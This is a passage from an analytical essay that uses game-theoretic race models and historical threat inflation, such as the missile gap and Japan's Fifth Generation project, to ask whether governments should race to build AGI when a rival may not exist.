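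*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) examines fear that takes little account of how unlikely a harm is, using examples such as Americans who gave up flying or bought gas masks after September 11. If people fear a rival in this way, lowering the estimated chance that one exists from 5% to 1% may do little to reduce their demand for a race.

### Racing as insurance

Governments can still have good reason to guard against unlikely disasters, just as people reasonably insure houses that will probably never burn down. In Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein grants that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, goes further and defends precautions against catastrophic worst cases. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians may delay precautions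 when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

An advocate of racing can fairly use this argument. Discovering later that there was no competitor would not prove that racing was a mistake, just as a year without a claim does not prove that insurance was a waste.

But fire insurance does not make fires more likely, whereas racing for AGI may cause a catastrophe or create the rival it was meant to beat. Officials who account for these effects may still find racing worthwhile, but they cannot defend it merely by pointing out that insurance is prudent.

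They should also compare racing with other precautions, because racing can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another option. In the case above where *p* is 4%, *q* is 1% and the race provokes nobody, racing saves 30 in expected losses from defeat and costs 25, including the risk of catastrophe, for a net gain of 5. Suppose a programme of surveillance and laboratory security costs 1 and cuts the chance of defeat from 4% to 3%. It saves 10, for a net gain of 9. With other numbers, racing could be the better choice.

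### When both sides reason this way

In the rule above, *p* is an estimate that officials make. But a foreign government may be making a similar estimate about them, and each will know that the other is doing so. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how this can turn a very small chance of an aggressive rival into a certain arms race.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each has a private cost of building, *c*, which covers money, other goals forgone and the leader's own scruples. A state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*. A state that arms alone gains *μ*, which is small. The payoffs to one state are:

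| | Other side arms | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| **Hold back** | −*d* | 0 |

Every possible cost of arming is below *d*, so a state that is sure the other will arm prefers to arm too. A state whose cost is above *μ* prefers to hold back if the other does, as in a trust dilemma. A state whose cost is below *μ* is a committed armer, meaning that it arms whatever the other does. Neither state knows the other's cost, but both know how likely each possible cost is.

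Suppose, using invented numbers, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, *d* is 120 and *μ* is 1. The other side then has a 1% chance of being a committed armer. Arming gives a state an average benefit of 2.19, made up of 0.99 from a 99% chance of being ahead and 1.20 from avoiding a 1% chance of losing 120. The state will therefore arm if its cost is below 2.19, even if it is not a committed armer.

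Each side can work this out about the other, so the chance that the other side will arm rises from 1% to at least 2.19%. This raises the benefit of arming to 3.61. States with costs up to 3.61 will then arm too, which raises the benefit to 5.29, then to 7.30, and so on. By the seventeenth round the benefit is above 100, and a state will arm whatever its cost. All this reasoning can happen before anyone has built anything. A smaller initial chance of a committed armer only adds more rounds.

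Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost of arming *c*. Here *F*(*c*) is the chance that the other side's cost is no higher than *c*, and *d* is the loss from being unarmed when the other side arms. The condition means that if every state with a lower cost than yours is going to arm, your expected loss from staying unarmed is at least as large as your cost of arming. When it holds, any nonzero chance of a committed armer, however small, is enough for the fear to spread to states with any cost of arming. The model then has only one equilibrium, in which both sides arm.

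The condition can fail even if committed armers are just as common. Suppose that low costs are rarer, with *F*(*c*) = (*c*/100)², so that only 1% of possible states have a cost below 10 and only 25% below 50. Let *μ* be 10, which keeps the chance of a committed armer at 1%, and keep *d* at 120. The same reasoning now stops when the chance of arming reaches about 1.3%. Both sides could still arm if each expected the other to, but the 1% chance no longer forces them to. The result depends on how many states are nearly willing to arm, because they pass the fear on to more peaceful ones.

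The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that such spirals are partly due to irrationality. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both states are rational and correctly expect each other to arm, even though both would almost certainly have preferred that neither did. For AGI, this means that two reluctant governments could end up racing, so a race would not prove that either had been aggressive or had misread its intelligence reports.

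The model fits an absent rival that could try to build AGI but would rather not. It does not fit a secret programme that officials have only imagined, because there is nobody to frighten, or a lagging country with no chance of winning, because the leader would lose far less than *d* by holding back against it.

The fear also depends on substantial uncertainty about the other side. If each state knows the other's cost to within a narrow range, the multiplier condition fails. If even one side's preferences are common knowledge, the fear cannot spread. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) reviews conflict models and draws a similar contrast between public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, and private ones, which lead to conflict.

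### When talking prevents the race

Two reluctant states have trouble reassuring each other just by saying they are reluctant, because every state, including a committed armer, wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because a state gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race would still be certain if all the tougher states sent a hawkish message and all the milder ones sent a dovish message.

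But they find another equilibrium in which talk works. In it, states fall into three groups by their cost of arming. Very tough states, which include all the committed armers, have the lowest costs. Fairly tough states have slightly higher costs, and normal states have the highest. Fairly tough states send the hawkish message, and all the others send the dovish one.

| Messages | What the two states do |
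|---|---|
| Both hawkish | Neither arms |
| One hawkish, one dovish | Both arm |
| Both dovish | Normal states hold back, very tough states arm |

Two hawkish messages lead to peace, odd as that seems, because only fairly tough states send them. These states mainly want to do whatever the other side does, and by sending the hawkish message they learn exactly what that will be. Very tough states send the dovish message because they want the other side unarmed, while normal states send it sincerely.

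The fairly tough states would have passed the fear on. Once they have identified themselves, a normal state that has exchanged dovish messages need fear only the very tough. If committed armers are rare enough, so are the very tough, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero. But a normal state will occasionally hold back against a very tough one that has lied. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk cannot prevent the race without some risk of this.

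They find both sincere and insincere doves in history. Britain sincerely tried to stop its naval race with Germany in 1912, but Germany took a hawkish line. In 1935 Hitler agreed to a treaty that limited Germany's fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but he did not intend to respect it. Both sides may have been sincere doves when they agreed to the test ban treaty of 1963.

Some experimental evidence supports the more hopeful result. In *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) had people play a version of the game in a laboratory and found that communication made them less likely to choose the strategies that lead to an arms race. In a related experiment, Khan found no statistically significant evidence that recommendations from a third party provoked conflict. However, the players faced much lower stakes than governments do in a real arms race.

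Talk is less promising when states are unsure about the technology as well as about each other. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) studied two countries that do not know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because they do not know how much an attacker would gain from current military technology. Each country receives a slightly unreliable signal of that gain. One country may be sure that they are in a trust dilemma, and sure that the other is sure too, yet doubt whether the other knows that the first is sure. In their model, doubts of this kind are enough to make both countries defect.

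Acharya and Ramsay found that cheap talk often failed to help. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, countries have different private costs, so they want different things from a conversation and their messages can be informative. When the uncertainty is about facts that affect both countries, those differences disappear, and a country that plans to defect has an incentive to say what a cooperative one would say. Acharya and Ramsay proved their result only for certain forms of communication.

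Governments considering AGI face both kinds of uncertainty. They do not know how much a foreign leader fears losing control of AGI, and that fear resembles a private cost. No one knows whether AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage. Reassurances can reduce the first uncertainty but do little to resolve the second.

Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals would often work where cheap talk fails. For AGI, a costly signal might be a pause that gives up part of a lead. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models costly messages between rivals and finds that the messages make conflict less likely to start. But if the messages might leak, a conflict that starts anyway lasts longer, because a leak creates a public record of failed reconciliation.

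## What race models predict when the leader is far ahead

Under the rule in the last section, a state gains little by racing if its rival is too far behind to win. We can check this against formal models of races, which differ in how the leader behaves as its lead grows. In some models it slows down and takes more care. In others the size of the lead makes no difference, and in one the leader has more reason to race when it is far ahead than when its rival has drawn level.

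### Why a follower gives up

The best theoretical reason to doubt that a state would race without a competitor comes from the economics of patents. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled firms that watch each other's progress while competing for a prize that only the first to finish gets. A follower with no way to overtake gives up or cuts its spending, because it would pay for research and win nothing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, call this effect on the follower the discouragement of laggards. The leader can then slow down and spend less.

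Here is an example with invented numbers. The prize is worth 100, no matter when it is won. The leader needs 12 months of work at full speed and the follower needs 18. Full speed costs 3 a month, while normal speed costs 1 a month and is half as fast. If the follower starts at full speed, the leader sees this, does the same and finishes six months before the follower could. The follower would have spent 36 by then and won nothing, so it never starts. The leader can then work at normal speed, finishing in 24 months and paying 24 instead of 36.

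If AGI works like this, a state with a long lead should be the last to race. But the result depends on several conditions.

One is that the leader must notice the follower in time. Suppose the follower works at full speed for *t* months unnoticed, while the leader continues at normal speed. The follower then has 18 − *t* months of full-speed work left, and the leader has 12 − *t*/2. These are equal when *t* is 12, so a follower that stays hidden for more than a year will win even if the leader then sprints. In this example, the leader can safely go without information for up to twice the length of its lead. A long lead therefore makes up for poor intelligence, and a secret programme is a good reason to race only if it could stay secret for a long time. Secrecy would be hard if the programme needed the huge data centres that Katzke and Futerman expect other states to notice.

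The follower must also be unable to leapfrog. Suppose that any follower, however far behind, has a 2% chance each month of a breakthrough that takes it straight to the goal. The leader would then lose about 38% of the time at normal speed and about 22% at full speed. That reduction adds about 17 to the leader's payoff, which is more than the 12 that full speed subtracts compared with normal speed, so the leader races regardless of the length of its lead. Theft of a finished model would also be a leapfrog.

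Finally, a dominant firm may want to keep out competitors that do not exist yet. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) showed why a monopolist may outbid a newcomer for a patent. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 a year, and each firm would earn 40 if the newcomer got the patent. The newcomer gains 40 from entering, but the monopolist loses 60 by letting it in, so the monopolist will pay more. It may even buy a patent it never uses.

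The best economic case for racing without a present competitor is a monopolist that tries to get a patent before a newcomer does, because the newcomer only has to be possible. A state that values its dominance more than others value parity is in a similar position. But the monopolist only needs to get the patent slightly before the newcomer would, so it has no reason to hurry if the newcomer is years away.

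### How a lead buys safety

In a patent race, a firm risks only its money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk that the winner causes a disaster. Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds AI first. Its AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

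A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, *e* is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.1. The follower would then have almost a 10% chance of success, which is better than losing and getting nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.5. The follower could then overtake only by abandoning safety entirely, and would gain nothing by doing so.

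In general, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster, and one that is 1 or more ahead runs no risk. Halving enmity halves the lead needed for complete safety. This agrees with the patent-race result, except that here the leader uses its lead to take precautions instead of to save money.

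Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know about capabilities. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. With no information, teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own, and with public information, each team knows everyone's.

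Take two teams again, with *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2. With no information, each team chooses complete safety. With private information, a team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The table shows the risk of disaster when the leader's capability is 1.2:

| Rival's capability | Lead | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 90% |
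| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.4 × 100 = 40% | 0% |

Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the risk is zero with no information, 1/3 with private information and 5/12 with public information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore warned that information about rivals can be a hazard. (They found exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private.)

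A leader whose rival is far behind is safer knowing it. In the last row, finding this out removes a 40% risk of disaster. The average is high because close races are common. In this example, three-quarters of races have a lead of less than 1. The no-information setting is safe only if teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this situation in 2013, but it doesn't describe a state that knows it is ahead.

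Adding teams makes matters worse in the no-information and public settings. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) similarly found that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### Laggards that keep racing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when information is public, the follower does not try to overtake because the leader gives up just enough safety to make the attempt worthless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows each state only two policies. A state can pause, which means taking every precaution, or race, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, so a pause here is closer to very careful development than to a halt.

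In their most hostile case, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −*C*. If *C* is 2, for instance, catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. The table applies their formulas to this case, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each entry is the value of *C* above which a state pauses, and the columns run from a level contest to a long lead:

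| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | Always pauses | Always pauses |
| Leader, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | Always pauses |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 | 17.8 |

As the lead grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. When *C* is 2, two evenly matched states face a trust dilemma. If one state instead has an 88% chance of winning, it pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". A long lead removes the leader's reason to race, but the danger remains because a desperate laggard may still win by cutting corners.

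In the model, the leader does better by pausing even after taking into account that the laggard will race, so the laggard's racing does not give it a reason to race too. With a 95% chance of winning, the leader pauses even if catastrophe is no worse than defeat.

Roussel and colleagues relate their results to those of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who studied how developers invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they do not fully know one another's capabilities. They cite that work to support the claims that developers are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, and that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

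Experiments also provide some evidence that laggards take more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two players choose a safe or an unsafe move in each round. A safe move costs money and gains 1 unit of progress. An unsafe move gains 1.5 units but raises the player's own risk of a setback. The players do not know how many rounds there will be, and whoever is ahead at the end takes the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than those who were ahead.

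That fits Roussel and colleagues' model better than it fits the patent race, where followers give up. But unlike a player in Domingos and Han's game, a government can save money by dropping out. A country that puts its AI budget into factories and hospitals has in effect made that choice.

### When the danger stops deterring the leader

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when two identical countries will accelerate their work at the expense of safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents risks such as war or loss of control.

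A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 16, and any *c* above 16 makes mutual restraint stable.

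The model treats the countries as identical, so it has no variable for a lead, but an example can show the effect of one. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of being first if both countries are cautious and a 98% chance if it accelerates alone. Accelerating then gains it only 3% of 80, or 2.4. A cost of 5 would deter this leader from accelerating, but it would not deter either of two evenly matched countries.

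In the model, a leader that thinks its rival is already accelerating loses its whole reason for caution. It expects both countries to incur *c* whatever it does, so even a tiny improvement in its chances makes accelerating worthwhile. A false belief that the rival is accelerating is therefore very damaging. This result assumes that a second country's acceleration adds nothing to the danger, and Abraham and colleagues note that relaxing this assumption would change the game.

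They also model a longer contest in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development yields higher returns in the meantime.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a starker result using real options, a theory of when to delay an irreversible investment. Great uncertainty normally makes waiting more valuable, because an investor who waits can avoid a serious mistake. Tan argues that waiting no longer protects the investor if a rival's mistake would do the investor as much harm as one of its own.

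Suppose an AGI system has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and would do 500 of damage to everyone if it failed. The winner takes the whole prize, worth *V*. A state can expect 0.8*V* − 100 − 10 if it deploys first and −100 if its rival does. The 100 cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever *V* is above 12.5. But the expected payoff from deploying is positive only if *V* is above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where both states rush to deploy a system even though each expects a net loss.

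The damage cancels out only if a rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system. If no rival is ready, waiting is worth 0 instead of −100, so the state should wait until its own system is safer or more valuable. Tan agrees that the leader can behave like a monopolist and put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. But near the end of the race, a laggard that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

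A leader that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further motive to deploy first. In the same example, if the rival's system would have only a 70% chance of being safe, letting the rival go first means an expected loss of 150. The leader would then be willing to deploy a system with no value, at an expected loss of 110, to deploy before the rival does. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It could justify a reckless deployment by a well-meaning leader that wrongly believed its rival was ready to deploy.

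### When a lead is valuable in itself

Most of these models have a finish line, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms without one. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, so a longer lead is always worth more. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

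If the risk is low, the firms race forever. At moderate risk, there are two equilibria. In one, both firms race whatever happens. In the other, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may slow down and let it. Once the firms are level, if they are not too far ahead of safety research, both advance at its speed. At high risk, only pacing remains an equilibrium of these two.

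How does the leader's choice depend on its lead? In one of their examples, the leader starts at the limit of what safety research can handle, and racing forever is worth 0.345 for each unit of its current profit. Their formulas give the following values for slowing down at once:

| Lead | Value of slowing down at once | Value of racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
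| 1 | 0.333 | 0.345 |

A leader does better to slow down when its lead is short and to race when its lead is long. This is the opposite of what happens in the models of Armstrong and Roussel. When the firms are level, each slows down because the other does too. But if a leader that is far ahead slows down, the follower keeps racing until it catches up. In this example, the leader's profits meanwhile stay flat when they could have been growing.

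The reversal happens only at moderate risk, because at high enough risk the leader slows down even with a very long lead. It also requires a follower that never gives up, since a follower that is not trying gets no closer when the leader slows down.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. An extra unit of capability adds the same amount of security however far ahead the state is, so its lead never gives it a reason to slow down. A government that wants "as large of a lead as possible", in Jake Sullivan's phrase, has much the same preferences.

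Which kind of model fits AGI depends on why being ahead matters. Advocates of racing usually say that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. This implies a race with a finish line, which a state well ahead of its nearest rival can approach carefully. If advocates instead value every additional month of lead, they need to explain what the extra lead is for, because they can no longer appeal to the special danger of coming second.

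### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

The payoff tables in the debate over racing are much simpler than these models, but they show clearly which assumptions matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, and revise it in three steps. The numbers are payoffs to one state:

| Outcome | Advocates' view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
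|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change to the payoffs lowers the value of a mutual race, because such a race raises the risk of catastrophes such as war or an AI takeover. Each state still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

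Next, they lower the value of racing alone, because getting AGI first may not bring a decisive advantage. Rivals might stay close behind, steal the model or sabotage the project. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, so racing is no longer strictly better whatever the rival does. They also raise the value of mutual restraint, since states that cooperate can work together on safety and reduce the risk of war. The result is a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

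An advocate of racing can fairly object that the last step assumes cooperation will work. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favor the advocate by counting the risks of a race only when both states race, although a state racing alone could lose control of its AI too. Katzke and Futerman count the dangers of racing alone, so they reach a trust dilemma without needing any extra benefits from cooperation.

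They also conclude that the more a state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confidence it needs in its rival before it holds back. Inspections of an agreement could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough.

Neither pair of writers includes a lead in the payoffs, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the benefits of racing should fall in the same way if the opponent would probably lose. A lead should also change the bottom row of the table. Holding back alone is worth 0 because the rival is expected to win, but a rival that is far behind might not win even then. If the leader gets 2 instead of 0, then in the final column holding back gives it 5 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, while racing gives it 3 or 1. The leader should therefore hold back whatever the rival does, so it no longer needs to trust the rival.

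### The missing case

Nearly all of these models assume two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another version of Tan's paper, defends the assumption of two evenly matched players as consistent with the current race between the United States and China. But whether that race exists is part of what is in dispute. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a pause makes a state less secure "if their opponent continues to race", and the model assumes that an opponent exists.

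Few race models allow a state to be wrong about its competitor. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same accurate information and leave differing perceptions for later work. Roussel and colleagues also leave uncertainty about the gap for later, though they expect it would make restraint easier.

*Racing to Ruin* comes closer. Its two firms start level, and each can stop for good at any time. Neither knows whether the other is rational or a "crazy type" that will never stop. In the version of the model where both would be better off stopping at once, low enough trust leads them to race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational. A mistaken belief is enough to cause the race, much as fear is in Baliga and Sjöström's model. But both firms are real, and each one's racing endangers the other.

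We can adapt the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues to get some idea of what happens without a second firm. Suppose a team knows its own capability and thinks another team exists with probability *q*. Any other team has the same doubt and chooses complete safety. If the first team lowers its own safety by one percentage point, it raises its chance of beating an existing rival by half a point. But it also adds one point of risk in every case where it would have won anyway, including every case with no rival. Even the weakest possible team benefits from cutting safety only if *q*/2 is greater than 1 − *q*, which requires *q* to be above two-thirds.

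This result is much more reassuring than the 1% suspicions of the last section because Armstrong and colleagues assume that losing to a rival is never worse than a disaster. If we raise enmity from 1 to 100, so that losing is far worse than a disaster, the critical value of *q* falls to about 2%. The calculation also takes *q* as given, whereas a government has to estimate it from evidence that may be incomplete or misleading.

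## How a rival's strength gets overestimated

In most of the models in the last section, competitors have accurate beliefs about each other. Governments seldom do, because rivals keep their programmes secret and many of the people who describe a rival to officials stand to gain by alarming them. Honest analysts may overestimate a rival because their evidence is poor, and people who want money, contracts or lighter rules may make the rival sound stronger than their evidence warrants. Both problems contributed to the most famous false alarm of the Cold War.

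### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Americans had no intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in service. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated in a now-declassified report that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in service during 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest.

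U.S. intelligence agencies had worked out how many missiles Soviet industry could produce, but they knew much less about how many Soviet leaders had ordered. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights stopped in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made high estimates easier to believe by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

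Politicians called the expected American shortfall the "missile gap". John F. Kennedy warned of it as a senator in 1958 and campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, but much of his evidence came from secret reconnaissance, which he would not publish.

Satellites settled the matter. The first one to return usable film, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights before it. By September 1961 the agencies had enough pictures to cut their estimate sharply:

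| Date of judgment | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Historians' later count for September 1961 | 4 missiles in service at one site |

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a RAND Corporation analyst advising the Pentagon on nuclear war plans. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls visiting the headquarters of Strategic Air Command that August, when its commander believed that the Soviets had about 1,000 ICBMs. A month later Ellsberg learned that they had four. The United States had about 40, so it was ahead by ten to one.

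Ellsberg thought the number showed that Soviet leaders were not rushing to build a force for a surprise attack. He and his colleagues had assumed they were, but the Soviet Union could have built hundreds of missiles and had built only four. Its first ICBM was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a huge launch site, so Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for something better. The American analysts had been roughly right about Soviet engineering but wrong to assume that a hostile state would build everything it could.

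When evidence is thin enough to support several readings, an organization can sincerely prefer the one that suits it. In June 1961, Air Force intelligence argued for a higher estimate of Soviet missiles than the joint one, while Army and Navy intelligence thought that the Soviets had only a few. The Air Force would operate any ICBMs that the United States built in response, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Each service therefore had a reason to favor its own estimate, but none of them was necessarily lying.

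Learning that there was no missile gap did little to shrink the American programme. Kennedy had speeded up missile production in early 1961, before the satellite pictures were conclusive, but his administration set the final size of the force after it knew the truth. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the strategic scholar Desmond Ball explained these numbers largely by campaign promises and by bargaining with an Air Force that wanted far more. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House advisers thought that 450 of the new Minuteman missiles would do as well as 950. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered".

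McNamara gave a more respectable reason in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. Missiles take years to build, so he had to plan against the force the Soviets might have by the time his own was ready. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. This is a fair defence of caution in early 1961, but a less convincing defence of everything that followed, because he had much better information by the end of that year.

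### Japan's Fifth Generation

A rival's strength can also be overestimated when its programme is public. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason, converse and translate. Japanese companies had recently taken much of the world market for memory chips, so Americans had some reason to take the plan seriously. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national response.

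That year the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners promised a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman write in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that DARPA's computer scientists already wanted such a programme for their own reasons, and that the Japanese project helped to sell it to Congress.

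Japan spent around $400 million. Its engineers built working parallel computers and the software to run them, but few people outside the project wanted either, and in 1992 the ministry offered to give the software away. DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice as much as the rival that had alarmed the Americans. Its program helped advance parallel computing and speech recognition, but neither country came close to the general machine intelligence that DARPA's planners had hoped for.

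Japan had announced its aims publicly, so secrecy doesn't explain the overestimate. Observers mistook an ambitious plan for a forecast. If Roland and Shiman are right, some observers had little reason to look closely, because the Japanese threat was useful to them.

### Why insiders inflate threats

The political scientist Jack Snyder offers a general explanation in *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why great powers so often expand further and make more enemies than is good for them. He argues that the benefits of an aggressive policy go mainly to a few groups, such as a military service, a ministry or an industry, while the whole country shares the burden. Those groups therefore have more reason to organize for the policy than everyone else has to resist it. They also tend to know more than anyone else about the weapons and the enemy, so outsiders have trouble checking their claims.

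Few groups are strong enough to get their way alone, so several trade support, a practice known as logrolling. They then need a public argument that covers everyone's demands, and a deadly foreign threat does this much better than a list of private benefits. Eventually the leaders who repeat the argument may come to believe it, or voters may hold them to it, an effect Snyder calls "blowback".

Snyder thought that democracies corrected such myths better than most states, because many groups in a democracy can challenge one another's claims. The armed services' 1961 dispute gives his view some support, since the Army and Navy came much closer to the truth than the Air Force did.

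Snyder's theory needs adjusting for AI. American AI companies have inside information about the technology, including what their unreleased models can do and how soon better ones may arrive. They have no comparable information about the Chinese government's plans, and an intelligence agency can often check what they say about those plans. Officials will find it much harder to check a company's claim that AGI is two years away. Snyder's reasoning therefore suggests that such a company will find it easier to persuade officials that AGI is near and would be decisive than that a particular Chinese project exists.

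### How American companies used the race with China

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is a historical study of the American story of an AI race with China. Liu's account of the study in *Transformer* traces the story through advertisements, testimony, policy submissions, appointments, donations and contracts, and compares it with the policies that the people telling it wanted.

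The story took hold in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used it to argue against regulation. In 2018, after Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal, the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. Defence companies used the same fear to seek funding. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares data for AI developers, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

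Under President Biden, the emphasis moved to holding China back. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 became a concern about China in particular, including what it might do if it reached AGI first. After ChatGPT's release, more officials came to think that AGI was near and that the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage.

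Liu reports that several of the people and organizations behind this turn had links to Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. This part of the history fits Snyder's theory less well, because many of these people seem to have been worried about catastrophe, not looking for contracts. (Open Philanthropy, under its new name of Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Liu discloses.)

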